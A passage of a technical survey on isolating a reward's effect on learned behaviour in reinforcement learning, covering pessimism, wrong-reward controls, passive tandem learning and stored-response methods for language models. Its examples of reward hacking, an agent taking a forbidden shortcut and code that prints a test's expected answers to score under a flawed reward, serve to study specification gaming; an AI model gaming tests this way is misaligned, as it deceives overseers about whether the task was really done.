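where $\iota$ is a logarithmic factor that also depends on the allowed probability of failure. When $\varepsilon$ is small, the first term dominates. Jin and colleagues also proved that any algorithm with the same guarantee needs at least on the order of $S^2AH^2/\varepsilon^2$ episodes. The two results leave a gap in the dependence on $H$, but they agree on $S^2$. Learning a good policy for one reward known in advance takes only about $SAH^2/\varepsilon^2$ episodes, so serving every possible reward costs an extra factor of $S$.

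Their proof of the lower bound suggests where this factor comes from. In a state from which each action leads at random to one of $S$ others, a learner that knows the reward needs only one number per action, the average reward at its destinations. Estimating that average to within $\varepsilon$ takes about $1/\varepsilon^2$ samples, however many destinations there are. If the learner must be ready for any reward specified later, it needs all $S$ probabilities for each action, which takes about $S/\varepsilon^2$ samples.

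Comparing two rewards by running a separate search for each would take about twice as much data as a single search. In an environment with 10,000 states, preparing for every reward would take about 10,000 times as much data as a single search, ignoring constants and powers of $H$. Jin and colleagues left open whether a few rewards fixed in advance would need the extra factor of $S$, because their proof of the lower bound relies on an unlimited number of rewards. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (Steier, 2025), a survey of theoretical results from 2018 to 2025, still lists the factor of $S$ as the extra data needed to support any later reward.

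The theorem applies to environments small enough to tabulate. A robot with continuous joint angles has no finite $S$, and a neural network must generalize to unseen states from similar ones it was trained on. For such environments, ExORL offers evidence that broad exploration can support several tasks, but it doesn't guarantee that the same data will support another task.

### Extrapolation error and pessimism

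Poor coverage does its damage in a particular way. Many off-policy algorithms learn an estimate $Q(s,a)$ of the return that follows an action, by repeatedly moving it towards the target

$$r(s,a)+\gamma\,Q(s',a'),$$

where $s'$ is the recorded next state and $a'$ is the action that the current policy would take there. The dataset supplies $s$, $a$ and $s'$. But nobody may have taken action $a'$ in state $s'$, and then the network's value for it is a guess. The resulting mistake is an extrapolation error.

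Such errors don't average out, because the policy tends to choose actions with high estimates. Suppose that in some state the dataset contains one action, worth 1, and that ten other actions, all worth 0, never occur. If the network's estimates for the ten are independent and normally distributed, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the highest is about 1.5 on average and exceeds the good action's value 82% of the time. The inflated estimate then enters the targets for earlier states and spreads backwards from there, and an offline learner cannot correct it by trying the action.

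In a paired comparison, extrapolation errors can make the two agents behave differently in ways that neither reward favours, because networks fitted to different rewards will make different estimates for untried actions. Repeating the training with several seeds shows how much of the difference is stable. Comparing each agent's predicted return with the return it actually earns under its own reward also helps, since a prediction far above the actual return is a typical sign of extrapolation.

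Offline algorithms usually guard against such errors with pessimism, a penalty on actions that appear rarely or never in the dataset. One simple version subtracts an amount proportional to $1/\sqrt{n(s,a)}$, where $n(s,a)$ is the number of times action $a$ occurs in state $s$. An action with one example gets ten times the penalty of an action with a hundred. Other versions keep the policy close to the recorded behaviour, or use the most pessimistic value function that fits the data.

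ExORL suggests that broad data reduce the need for this protection. On the exploratory datasets, plain TD3 usually beat the three protected algorithms. Yarats and colleagues suspect that diverse data make extrapolation less severe and let a learner combine pieces of different recordings more freely. The comparison was somewhat uneven because they tuned the protected algorithms on data from an agent trained for one running task. They also ran CQL with the weakest penalty they had tried, so its results provide little evidence about strong pessimism.

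Pessimism also makes the scale of a reward matter. Halving every reward leaves the best policy unchanged in ordinary reinforcement learning, but it doubles the relative weight of a fixed penalty. Suppose a rare action has an estimated return of 10 and a penalty of 5, while a common action has an estimated return of 4 and no penalty. The learner chooses the rare action, which scores 5 to the common action's 4. If all the rewards are halved, the rare action scores 0 and the common one scores 2, so the learner chooses the common action. Before comparing two rewards offline, researchers should therefore put them on a similar scale or show that the result doesn't depend on scale.

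### Good behaviour from wrong rewards

Pessimism can also hide a difference between two rewards. Li, Misra and colleagues (2023), in *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, trained about 16,000 offline agents, including those used only for tuning. Most learned either to make simulated robots walk, hop and run or to control a robot arm. The researchers used five algorithms and four versions of the reward: the true one, zero for everything, a random number between 0 and 1 for each transition, and the true reward with its sign reversed. They scored every agent by the true reward.

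On many datasets, training with the wrong rewards worked about as well as training with the true one, and sometimes better. The table gives results for ATAC, a strongly pessimistic algorithm, on a scale where a random policy scores about 0 and an expert about 100. "Medium" data come from a partly trained agent, "medium-replay" data include everything such an agent gathered during training, and "medium-expert" data combine recordings from a partly trained agent and an expert.

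| Dataset | Average score in the data | True reward | Zero | Random | Negated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, medium | 44.3 | 84.8 | 94.0 | 92.3 | 91.5 |
| Hopper, medium-replay | 15.0 | 101.5 | 65.7 | 77.2 | 48.1 |
| Half-cheetah, medium | 40.7 | 51.2 | 43.1 | 43.0 | 41.4 |
| Half-cheetah, medium-expert | 64.4 | 91.5 | 46.4 | 44.9 | 41.0 |
| Half-cheetah, random actions | −0.1 | 2.2 | 2.2 | 2.2 | 2.2 |

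In the first row, the negated reward penalizes the hopper for staying upright and moving forward, yet agents trained on it hopped about twice as well as the agent that generated the data. They stayed up for an average of 998 of a possible 1,000 steps, compared with 457 in the dataset.

A hopper episode ends when the robot falls, and the researchers removed the final transition, in which it falls, from the datasets with wrong rewards. Falling therefore leads to states that aren't in those datasets, and a pessimistic learner treats such states as very bad.

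This assumption can outweigh any reward within the data. Suppose rewards lie between −1 and 1 and the discount factor is 0.99. An agent that stays among recorded states forever and receives the worst reward at every step has a return of $-1/(1-0.99)=-100$. The settings that Li and colleagues used allow ATAC to assign values as low as −200. If ATAC assigns a value near −200 to leaving the data, for example by falling, then staying is preferable even with the worst reward at every step.

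Li and colleagues call this tendency a survival instinct, and they prove a general version of it. Let $\tilde r$ be whatever reward the dataset carries, and let $c(s,a)$ be 1 if the data-generating process never produces that state and action, and 0 otherwise. A sufficiently pessimistic algorithm approximately solves the problem

$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t\,\tilde r(s_t,a_t)\Big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t\,c(s_t,a_t)\Big]\le 0.$$

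The constraint excludes every policy that would eventually leave the data, and the reward only ranks the policies that remain. If all the remaining policies are good by the true reward, even training on a wrong reward will select a good one. Li and colleagues call such a dataset positively biased.

Constraining an agent to stay within the data makes it account for later steps, which copying the data's actions does not. In one small grid world, the dataset contained recordings of an agent that had to reach a key without touching lava. Recordings stopped early when the agent touched the lava, but an agent that reached the key could stay there indefinitely. A behaviour-cloning agent copied the common actions, many of which came from bad recordings, and failed. A pessimistic planner reached the key with zero, random and negated rewards, because only reaching the key let it stay within the data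 to the end.

### Why hopper and half-cheetah data differ

The half-cheetah is a two-legged running robot whose episodes always last 1,000 steps, even if it falls. An agent can therefore run badly and still stay within the data. On the half-cheetah medium dataset, agents trained on wrong rewards scored between 41 and 43, about the same as an agent that copied the recordings (42.2), while the true reward raised the score to 51.2. Pessimism still kept the agents close to the data, but that no longer implied better than average running.

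The medium-expert dataset shows the reward's influence most clearly. It contains both moderate and excellent running, so an agent can run in either style without leaving the data. Training with the true reward gave a score of 91.5, while training with the negated reward gave 41.0, which is close to the medium dataset's average. In both cases the agent learned the style that its reward favoured.

Variety in the data has a similar effect on hopper. The medium-replay dataset contains attempts by many versions of the learning agent, so it includes many ways to stay upright, some of which barely move the hopper forward. Agents trained with the true reward scored 101.5, while those trained with the worst of the wrong rewards scored 48.1. Li and colleagues conclude that collecting diverse data may be unnecessary or even harmful when good rewards are unavailable. Comparing rewards, however, calls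 for diverse data, because the reward has to affect what the agents learn. The exploratory datasets that Yarats and colleagues built are better suited to this.

Expert data are the opposite extreme. If every recording comes from an optimal policy, an algorithm that stays within the data will learn that policy whatever the reward. On the half-cheetah expert dataset, ATAC scored between 92 and 94 with all four rewards, even though every episode in that dataset has the same length.

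A dataset can also carry information about the goal after its rewards are removed. For the robot-arm tasks, Li and colleagues marked a recording as finished when the arm succeeded, and let failures run to the limit of 500 steps. The algorithm treats the successful end state as one the agent can stay in forever, so reaching the goal lets the agent remain within the data. Under the negated reward, long failures in the recordings have much higher returns than quick successes. Even so, ATAC agents trained on the negated reward inserted a peg successfully in 92% of attempts, compared with 82% for the true reward. Without the success marker, all recordings would last 500 steps and this bias would generally be absent. The requirement to collect data "without using either reward" must therefore also apply to the rules for stopping, marking and discarding recordings.

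Editing the data can replace part of a reward. Li and colleagues also deleted every unsafe transition from 16 datasets and trained ordinary pessimistic algorithms on the rest. The agents met the benchmark's safety limit in about half of the tasks, though they were trained without a penalty for unsafe behaviour. They did worst on tasks that involve driving in a circle, where specialised safe-learning methods also performed poorly.

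### What a null result can mean

Suppose a team uses one dataset to train two agents, one with the intended reward and one with a flawed reward, and the agents behave alike. The flaw may be harmless, or the dataset may have allowed only one kind of behaviour, in which case almost any pair of rewards would have given the same result. On the hopper medium dataset, even reversing the sign of the reward made little difference, but this does not mean that either sign is equally good for training a hopper in general.

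The opposite result, in which the agent still misbehaves under the intended reward, can also be misread. Under the retraining test, this would count as a fault in how the agent generalised. With a fixed dataset, though, the recordings might have contained no acceptable alternative. Li and colleagues warn that data can be biased against what the user wants, in which case the right reward would not produce the right behaviour. Their example is social bias, which relabelling alone may not correct.

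In their experiments, comparing the wrong-reward hopper and walker datasets with the originals changes both the reward and the data, because the researchers removed the final transitions only from the wrong-reward versions. On one walker dataset, CQL scored 81.4 with the original data and 2.0 with the zero reward and the final transitions removed. When the researchers kept the true reward but removed the final transitions, CQL scored 2.1. The missing transitions therefore explain the drop, and the reward made no measurable difference.

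Li and colleagues found that this removal had little effect on ATAC on most datasets. One exception was the hopper dataset of random actions, where ATAC scored 5.6 with the true reward and 22.6 with zero reward, but 18.8 with the true reward after the removal. Most of the apparent advantage of a zero reward disappears in this fairer comparison.

### Controls with wrong rewards

Li and colleagues recommend training every offline algorithm on wrong rewards as well as the true one. Let $J_{\text{zero}}$, $J_{\text{rand}}$ and $J_{\text{neg}}$ be the returns, by the true reward, of agents trained on zero, random and negated rewards, and let $\hat J^*$ be an estimate of the best possible return. Their estimate of a dataset's positive bias is

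$$\text{bias}=\frac{\hat J^*}{\max\{\hat J^*-\min(J_{\text{zero}},J_{\text{rand}},J_{\text{neg}}),\,0\}}.$$

If the best possible return is 100 and the worst of the three wrong-reward agents gets 60, the score is $100/(100-60)=2.5$. The score is 1 when the worst agent gets nothing and infinite when it matches the best possible return. In general, a score of $x$ means that the worst agent got a fraction $1-1/x$ of the best possible return, which is 60% for a score of 2.5.

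The best score is 100. In the table, the hopper medium dataset scores 11.8, the hopper medium-replay dataset scores 1.9, and both half-cheetah datasets with trained behaviour score 1.7. A high score is a clear sign that a null result on that dataset would mean little.

A low bias score is harder to interpret. The half-cheetah dataset of random actions gets 1.0, the lowest score in the table, but ATAC did equally badly with all four rewards, so the reward had no influence there either. The dataset was not the cause, since CQL scored 30.7 on it with the true reward and at most 1.0 with the wrong ones. The bias score should therefore appear next to the true-reward result, and it describes the combination of a dataset and an algorithm.

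The score also depends on where zero falls on the return scale. Adding 100 to every return in the example would make the best 200, the worst 160, and the score 5, even though the agents were the same. Comparisons between datasets need a common scale, such as the random-to-expert scale in the table.

For paired runs, it makes more sense to compare the controls on the behaviour in question than on the return. Suppose agents trained on the intended and the flawed reward both take a forbidden shortcut in 3% of tests. If agents trained on zero reward also take it in 3%, the dataset and the algorithm's pessimism are enough to produce that rate, and the comparison cannot show that the flaw is harmless. If the zero-reward agents take it in 40%, training on either reward has evidently reduced the behaviour, and the lack of a difference between the two is informative. The negated-reward control should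 use the negation of the intended reward, since that gives the strongest incentive to do the wrong thing within the data.

All these runs should share one set of training settings. Li and colleagues tuned the strength of pessimism separately for each dataset and reward, and chose the setting that scored best by the true reward. That was reasonable for showing what wrong rewards can achieve, but it gave their wrong-reward agents some indirect help from the true reward. In a paired comparison, it would also make the runs differ in their settings as well as their reward. A team could fix the settings in advance, or train with both rewards across the whole range of settings and report every result.

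If the controls reveal a strong bias, the best remedy is usually to add exploratory data and repeat all the runs. Weakening the pessimism is quicker, but it brings back extrapolation errors where coverage is poor. Either change alters which fixed-data effect the comparison measures. These controls come from work on simulated robots that receive exact readings of their own state. Li and colleagues did not test agents that learn from images, which they list as future work.

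## Training a second learner on the first run's data

A fixed dataset keeps the reward from influencing the data, but it doesn't reproduce how the data change during a real run as the policy improves. Researchers can preserve these changes by training one agent normally and passing everything it experiences to a second learner, which never acts during training. If the second learner is given a different reward, the two learners differ in reward but train on the same data.

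A second learner trained on the first run's data often fails even when it has the same reward as the first agent. Researchers who give the second learner a new reward therefore have to separate that failure from the effect of the reward.

### Kittens in a carousel

Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney (2021), in *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, call this arrangement tandem training. The active agent chooses the actions, and the passive agent learns only from the active agent's data.

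They modeled their experiment on one that the psychologists Richard Held and Alan Hein published in 1963. *Rediscovering Richard Held* (Bermejo, Hüg and Di Paolo, 2020) reviews that work. Kittens raised in the dark spent three hours a day in pairs in a lighted carousel. One kitten in each pair could walk, and a mechanism moved the other, which could not, to match, so both saw much the same things. Held and Hein then tested the kittens on a visual cliff, which has a shallow edge on one side and what looks like a deep drop on the other. The kittens that had walked could tell the two sides apart, but those that had ridden showed no sign of doing so. In a follow-up experiment, each kitten used one eye while it walked and the other while it rode. It later passed the test with the eye it had used while walking and failed with the other.

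Held and Hein concluded that self-generated movement is crucial for learning visual skills. Other researchers had trouble replicating this. One team found that kittens that could not walk still learned to judge depth if they had something interesting to watch, such as toy cars racing on a track, so the riders in the 1963 experiment may have paid less attention. *Where Is the Action in Perception?* mentions another possibility, that the riders saw just as well as the walkers but had no chance to connect what they saw with their own movements. The experiment shows that equal input need not lead to equal learning, but researchers still disagree about why.

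### The same effect in Atari games

*Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration* (Fujimoto, Meger and Precup, 2018) reports a similar result with a simulated one-legged robot. Two agents trained at the same time with the same algorithm. One acted and stored its experience in a buffer, and both learned from that buffer. The agent that did not act performed much worse in every trial. Its estimates of future reward diverged, while the acting agent's stayed stable.

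Ostrovski and colleagues matched the two learners more closely. Their active and passive agents start from different random weights but train on the same batches in the same order. Both use Double-DQN, an algorithm that learns an estimate $Q(s,a)$ of the return from each action. An agent normally takes the action with the highest estimate, but with a small probability $\varepsilon$ it takes a random one. Training lasts 200 million steps. The passive agent plays only during tests.

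Across 57 Atari games, the passive agent usually failed to learn adequately from data that were sufficient for an identical network. The two agents gave similar values to the actions the active agent preferred, but their values for other actions differed more. On average, after 100 million steps, they preferred different actions in more than 75% of the states in the active agent's data. In about 12 games, the passive agent greatly overestimated some values, and the errors grew during training.

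Ostrovski and colleagues also ran a forked version of the experiment to test whether the different starting weights explained this. They trained one agent normally for part of the run and then made an exact copy of it. The original stopped learning but kept playing, and the copy, as the passive agent, trained on the data from that play. The copy's policy was initially identical to the one generating the data, but its performance still fell rapidly in all but the easiest games.

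When the copy instead trained on the original's final replay buffer, its performance still fell, but more slowly. The buffer held data from many successive policies, so it was somewhat more varied than data from a single frozen policy.

### Coverage, bootstrapping and function approximation

Poor coverage is the obvious possible cause. An agent with 18 possible actions that acts at random 1% of the time takes any particular action it does not prefer about once in 1,800 visits to a state. Suppose both agents overestimate the value of such an action. The active agent begins to choose it, gets a lower return than it predicted, and lowers its estimate. The passive agent never tries the action during training, so its error remains until the test, when it chooses the action and soon reaches states that are rare in the data.

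The experiments support this account. When the active agent took more random actions during training, the passive agent's score rose substantially relative to the active agent's. The gap stayed about the same when the game itself sometimes repeated the last action instead of the chosen one, which made play less predictable without adding new kinds of action to the data. A larger replay buffer for the passive agent narrowed the gap, but it seemed to delay the failure more than prevent it.

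Bootstrapping, which uses a network's own estimates in its training targets, could make such errors worse by spreading them from one state to another. To test this, Ostrovski and colleagues calculated the passive agent's targets from the active agent's estimates, so that both networks trained on the same batches with the same targets. The passive agent no longer overestimated values compared with the active one, but it still failed to learn effectively in all but the easiest games. Bootstrapping therefore amplifies the problem but is not its main cause.

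A further forked experiment removed bootstrapping by training the passive copy to predict the returns that had followed the recorded actions, which is ordinary supervised learning. Its predictions became accurate, but the policy of choosing the action with the highest predicted return collapsed. This can happen because the prediction error depends almost entirely on actions that are common in the data, whereas choosing the best action requires good estimates for every available action.

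The remaining factor is function approximation. A table could keep a separate entry for each action in each state, but a neural network also changes its estimates for rare actions when it learns about common ones. When Ostrovski and colleagues let the passive agent share its lower layers with the active one, it did better the more layers they shared. When only the final layer was trained passively, it did as well as the active agent. Giving the passive agent more updates on each batch made it worse, so too little training was not the problem. The effect of network size is less clear, because the paper's main text and appendix give opposite descriptions of the results for width and depth.

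*Offline vs. Online Learning in Model-based RL* (Chen, Shi and colleagues, 2025) extended the tandem experiment to DreamerV3, an algorithm that learns a model of its environment and trains its policy inside that model. Across 31 tasks in robot control and simple games, passive agents generally did worse than active ones, even though a model of how the world works should in principle be more reusable than estimates of return. In a small maze, only the active agent reached the goal. The median square on its final path occurred 650 times in the replay buffer, compared with 37 times for the passive agent's path, so the passive agent had entered parts of the maze that the data barely covered.

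Here too, a policy in training tends to exploit errors in what the network has learned. The active agent then visits the places where the model's predictions are too optimistic and collects data that correct them. When Chen, Shi and colleagues gave the passive agents a world model equivalent to the active agent's throughout training, the passive agents still did worse, though by varying amounts. The policy network, as well as the world model, evidently contributes to the failure.

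### A control for learning passively

Suppose an active agent trained on the old reward takes a forbidden shortcut in 3% of tests. Passive learners trained on its data take the shortcut in 18% of tests with the old reward and 20% with the new one. Of the 17-percentage-point difference between the active agent and the passive learner with the new reward, 15 points come from learning passively and only 2 from the change in reward.

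A tandem comparison of rewards therefore needs a passive learner with the old reward as a control. In the earlier notation, the natural direct effect is the average of $Y(r',D(r))-Y(r,D(r))$, and this difference isolates the reward only if both terms involve the same way of learning. The second term must then come from the passive control rather than the active run, even though the active run also learned with $r$ from $D(r)$.

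If a passive learner has the same starting weights, batches and reward as the active agent, and the software is reproducible, it makes exactly the same updates and ends up as a copy. Used as a control, it would therefore show no harm from learning passively. A learner with the new reward diverges from the active agent at the first update on which the rewards differ, and from then on it cannot test its own estimates. The two passive learners should therefore start from the same weights as each other, but different weights from the active agent.

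Ostrovski and colleagues suggest using tandem training for comparisons of this kind. Their one example varies the algorithm rather than the reward. The active agent used Double-DQN and the passive one used QR-DQN, which estimates a distribution of returns for each action. The passive QR-DQN learned significantly better than a passive Double-DQN in some games and worse in others. Because the active agent produced the same kind of data in both cases, the difference could not come from better exploration by either passive learner.

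The old reward favours behaviour that the active agent was practising, so the control, a passive learner trained on that reward, has plenty of relevant data. The new reward may favour actions that are rare in the same data, which would leave its learner with larger extrapolation errors. Subtracting the control's result would then remove only part of the effect of passive learning. Researchers can check for this problem by recording how often the data contain each learner's preferred actions and by comparing predicted with actual returns, as with a fixed dataset. They can also reverse the tandem by training an active agent on the new reward and, from its data, a passive learner on each reward.

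An offline algorithm with a strong penalty on rare actions would probably make the passive learners more stable. But it could also hide the difference the researchers want to measure, as it did on the hopper data, where even reversing the reward had little effect.

### How much of its own data a learner needs

A passive learner does much better with a little experience of its own. Ostrovski and colleagues let both agents play and fill separate buffers, then trained the passive agent on a mixture of the two. When 10% to 20% of the mixture was its own data, the performance gap shrank substantially, and at half the gap disappeared. Chen, Shi and colleagues report that one of their agents matched the active agent's performance with interactions equal to only 6% of its offline dataset. That agent chose when to interact by monitoring its world model's errors, so the same amount of data collected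 at fixed intervals might help less.

Letting the second learner collect some of its own data brings back part of the original problem when comparing rewards, because that data depends on the learner's reward. In the two-room example, a learner that uses reward A on the visits recorded under reward B takes the shortcut 27% of the time. If a tenth of its training data comes from its own play instead, it soon goes right in most episodes and gets far more practice in the right-hand room than the agent trained on B did. The shortcut rate falls to about 9%. Passive learning does no harm in this example, so the whole drop comes from the reward's effect on the data, which the experimenter had meant to exclude.

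A better first remedy is to have the active agent take more random actions, which improves coverage without letting the new reward influence the data either passive learner trains on. This changes the dataset and can make the active agent play worse, so researchers should report $\varepsilon$ with the result. Adding exploratory data collected without a task reward has the same advantage, and Chen, Shi and colleagues found that such data reduced the losses of passive agents.

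If the learners fail without some experience of their own, researchers can repeat the comparison with several shares of it, such as 5%, 10% and 20%. If the difference between the results under the two rewards grows with the share, the learners' own data probably explain part of it, though the learners also become less passive as the share rises. At a share of 50%, learning is stable, but half the data differ between the learners.

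### One run, many rewards

A passive learner need not be a separate network. Nauman, Cygan and Abbeel (2026), in *Reward-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, train one agent on many rewards while it collects data under only one of them, the nominal reward. The method works when a program can calculate a reward from recorded components, such as speed, posture and effort:

$$r_\psi(s,a)=f(\psi,c_1(s,a),\dots,c_k(s,a)).$$

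Here $c_1,\dots,c_k$ are the components and $\psi$ contains the settings for combining them, for example as a weighted sum. The agent always acts with the nominal settings $\psi^*$, and the program stores the components with each transition. During training, the program draws a $\psi$ for each transition in a batch, using $\psi^*$ half the time and an alternative the other half. It calculates the reward under that $\psi$ and also gives $\psi$ to the network as an input, so the network can learn different behaviour for different rewards.

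Nauman and colleagues generated alternatives in two ways. One multiplies each setting by a random factor between 0.25 and 4. The other uses the rewards of different tasks for the same robot, so data from running can also train standing and walking.

Training on the alternative rewards improved results under the nominal reward. On 23 simulated control tasks, agents trained this way outperformed the ordinary version of the same algorithm, although every agent collected data under the nominal reward alone. Results also improved in benchmarks where one network learns several tasks. On a set of four tasks with a simulated dog, the agent reached about 75% of the maximum score after 150,000 steps, much faster than its counterpart without the alternative rewards.

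The trained agents could also change their behaviour when the researchers changed only the input $\psi$. One robot adjusted its running speed, another how high it stood, and a third how forcefully it moved. They did about as well under the alternative rewards as an agent that had collected data under all of them. For changes of this size, data collected under a single reward were evidently enough. A robot learning to run fast also runs slowly along the way, so its buffer probably contains useful data for a range of speeds.

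Larger changes to the reward were harder. In another experiment, agents trained for a million steps on one humanoid task, with seven others as alternatives, and then switched to one of those seven. In the most favourable combinations, they reached up to 40% of optimal performance immediately and up to 90% after another 250,000 steps under the new reward. Other combinations transferred less well. The extra steps added training as well as new data, so the improvement does not measure what the first run's data lacked. But Nauman and colleagues list coverage as a key limitation, because the agent may have trouble learning behaviour that the nominal policy rarely produces.

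The data therefore still depend on the reward used to collect them. If researchers used one such agent to compare the nominal reward with an alternative, they would be comparing an actively learned behaviour with a passively learned one. They could make the comparison fairer by collecting data under a third reward and treating both rewards of interest as alternatives. Neither would then have the advantage of guiding exploration, although the third reward might still lead to better coverage for one than for the other.

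When rewards share one network, training on one can also change the behaviour learned for another. This training also changes the data, because the same network chooses the actions. Sharing may partly explain why the method works so well, since the passive Atari agents also improved when they shared layers with the active one. But it makes it harder to attribute a behaviour to one reward, so two separate passive learners are easier to interpret for that purpose.

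### Importance weights

Methods that estimate action values can use recorded transitions without knowing how likely the agent was to choose the recorded actions. A policy gradient needs those probabilities, because its formula averages over the actions of the current policy. The standard correction weights each record by the learner's probability of producing it divided by the behaviour policy's probability of producing it.

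Let $\beta$ be the behaviour policy and $\pi$ the learner's policy. The importance weight of a trajectory is

$$w(\tau)=\frac{p_\pi(\tau)}{p_\beta(\tau)}=\prod_t\frac{\pi(a_t\mid s_t)}{\beta(a_t\mid s_t)}.$$

The probabilities of the starting state and of each transition are the same for both policies and cancel, so the weights can be calculated without knowing the rules of the environment. The calculation does require the behaviour policy's action probabilities, which is another reason to log them. If $\beta$ gives some probability to everything that $\pi$ might do, the weighted average of any quantity over the recorded trajectories equals, in expectation, its average under $\pi$. The ratio that PPO and GRPO clip is a weight of this kind for a single action.

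The correction becomes unreliable when a few records carry most of the weight. A common measure of this is the effective sample size,

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}\approx\frac{n}{\mathbb{E}_\beta[w^2]},$$

which is roughly the number of trajectories from $\pi$ itself that would be equally informative. If all the weights are equal, it is simply $n$.

Small differences between the policies compound over an episode. Suppose the behaviour policy chooses between two actions with probability 50% each, and the learner chooses them with probabilities 55% and 45%. The squared ratio of the learner's probability to the behaviour policy's then averages $0.55^2/0.5+0.45^2/0.5=1.01$ at each step. If the steps are independent, the average squared weight over 500 steps is $1.01^{500}\approx145$, so 10,000 trajectories have an effective sample size of about 69. The effective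 sample size would be about 3,700 over 100 steps, and the approximation gives less than one over 1,000 steps.

The measured effective sample size can also be high when the data are useless. Suppose a behaviour policy takes some action once in 1,000 decisions and the learner takes it half the time. The action is missing from 61% of samples of 500 decisions. In those samples, every decision has the same weight, about 0.5, so the first form of the formula gives 500. The true average of $w^2$ is about 250, so the effective sample size is really only about 2. The average weight reveals the problem here, because it should be close to 1 but is only 0.5. Fujimoto and colleagues note that reweighting cannot make up for likely actions that are missing from the data.

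Capping the weights keeps a few records from dominating, but it also biases the result towards the behaviour policy. If a record's weight should be 99 and the cap is 10, the record has only about a tenth of the effect it should have on the learner.

Weighting whole trajectories corrects the distribution of states as well as actions, so that the data resemble what the learner would have collected itself. With enough data, a learner that uses these weights and the new reward follows the same course, on average, as a new on-policy run with that reward. The comparison then estimates the total effect from old data, not the fixed-data effect. To measure the fixed-data effect, researchers should leave the recorded state visits unchanged and correct only for the action probabilities within each state. In longer episodes, the return after an action also depends on later actions, so to estimate it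 the learner needs either weights for those actions too or a value estimate of its own.

### Four learners in the two-room world

The two-room example can show what the crossed design measures. Reward A gives 1 for honesty in the right-hand room and 0 for everything else. Reward C, which earlier rewarded only the shortcut, now gives 2 for going left, 1 for the shortcut and 0 for honesty. As before, the tester places each agent in the right-hand room and records how often it takes the shortcut.

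An agent trained on A nearly always goes right by the end of training and gets about 108 units of practice in the room. An agent trained on C earns more by going left, so it gets only about 4. In the room, C rewards the shortcut exactly as strongly as A rewards honesty. With equal practice, a learner trained on C therefore takes the shortcut as often as a learner trained on A is honest.

In the crossed design, each reward trains one learner on each set of data. Assume that the updates are exact averages, with no sampling noise, and that they correct for the action probabilities in the room but leave the number of visits unchanged. The shortcut rates are then:

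| | Data from the run with A | Data from the run with C |
|---|---|---|
| Learner uses A | 1% | 27% |
| Learner uses C | 99% | 73% |

Replacing A with C raises the rate from 1% to 73%, a total effect of 72 percentage points. If we change the reward first, the rate rises by 98 points, then falls by 26 when we change the data. If we change the data first, the rate rises by 26 points, then by another 46 when we change the reward. The reward accounts for 136% of the total effect in the first order and 64% in the second, so its share depends on the order, as with the vase behind the door.

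Changing the data changes the shortcut rate by 26 points in both calculations, but in opposite directions. Every agent starts with a shortcut rate of 50%, and practice moves it towards whatever its reward favours. Switching to C's data gives a learner less practice, which leaves more shortcuts under reward A and fewer under reward C. Averaging the two calculations attributes all 72 points to the reward and none to the data, which hides the data's large effect on every learner. Reporting all four rates avoids this.

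A real experiment would have to estimate its updates from a limited number of records. Near the end of the run with A, the recorded agent takes the shortcut in about 1% of its visits, while the learner with C would take it in about 99%. Each recorded shortcut therefore gets a weight of about 99, and 10,000 recorded visits are only about as informative as 100 visits made under the learner's own policy. With unlimited data, the learner would approach the 99% in the table, but with a modest number of records it could end up far from it.

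With neural networks, the crossed design also needs six training runs instead of four if learning passively affects the results. Two active agents, one for each reward, generate the data, and four passive learners each train on one combination of reward and data. Using the active agents for the two combinations where the reward matches the data would give those combinations an advantage that the other two lack. The gap between each active agent and the passive learner with the same reward and data measures that advantage.

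Training several passive learners on one stream shows how much the result depends on their starting weights, but they all learn from whatever the active agent happened to find. If it found an exploit by luck, every learner's data contains that exploit. Researchers therefore also need several active runs for each reward. Five streams per reward, with one learner of each kind on every stream, would take 10 active runs and 20 passive ones. Each passive learner needs the full amount of network training but interacts with the environment only during testing.

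## Holding the responses fixed when training language models

Single-turn language tasks make it easier to give two learners the same data, because the prompts are fixed and changing the reward can affect only the responses. An experimenter can store a pool of responses, score each one with both rewards, and train both learners on that pool instead of on responses they generate themselves.

Three common methods work with stored responses: picking the best of several, training on pairs of a better and a worse response, and fine-tuning on the responses that pass a filter. Researchers can use any of them to compare two rewards, but the methods differ in what they hold fixed.

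### Picking the best of four

Suppose a model has to write a function, and the prompt includes five example tests, one of which is wrong. The intended reward is the share of hidden, correct tests that the function passes. The flawed reward is the share of the five visible tests it passes. The model writes four responses.

| Response | Intended reward | Flawed reward |
|---|---|---|
| Correct function | 1.0 | 0.8 |
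| Code that prints the five expected answers | 0.1 | 1.0 |
| Function with a small bug | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Function that doesn't run | 0 | 0 |

In best-of-n selection, a program gives the user whichever of $n$ responses has the highest score. With all four responses, the correct function scores highest under the intended reward, and the printed answers score highest under the flawed reward. The responses are the same under both rewards and no model is trained, so the choice can differ only because of the scores.

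The same pool also gives the results for smaller $n$. Averaging over every way of drawing $n$ of the four responses, the printed answers win this often:

| $n$ | Intended reward | Flawed reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 25% |
| 2 | 17% | 50% |
| 3 | 0% | 75% |
| 4 | 0% | 100% |

In a pool of $N$ responses without ties, the response that ranks $j$th from the bottom is the best of $n$ drawn at random without replacement with probability $\binom{j-1}{n-1}/\binom{N}{n}$, so one large pool per prompt is enough to plot the whole curve against $n$. At $n=1$ the reward has no influence, so the experimenter can check, without extra sampling, that the two conditions start out equal.

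Best-of-n shows what a reward favours among the responses a model already writes. It cannot make any response more than $n$ times as probable as before. If the model prints the expected answers once in 100,000 responses, then with $n=16$ the user sees them at most 16 times in 100,000, whereas reinforcement learning could make them the model's usual response. Best-of-n also doesn't train the model, so it can't show whether a shortcut rewarded on one prompt would spread to others.

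### Relabelling pairs

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) and identity preference optimisation (IPO) train a model on pairs of responses to the same prompt. Let $y_w$ be the winner of a pair, $y_l$ the loser, and $\pi_0$ the model before training. The margin

$$m=\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_0(y_w\mid x)}-\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_0(y_l\mid x)}$$

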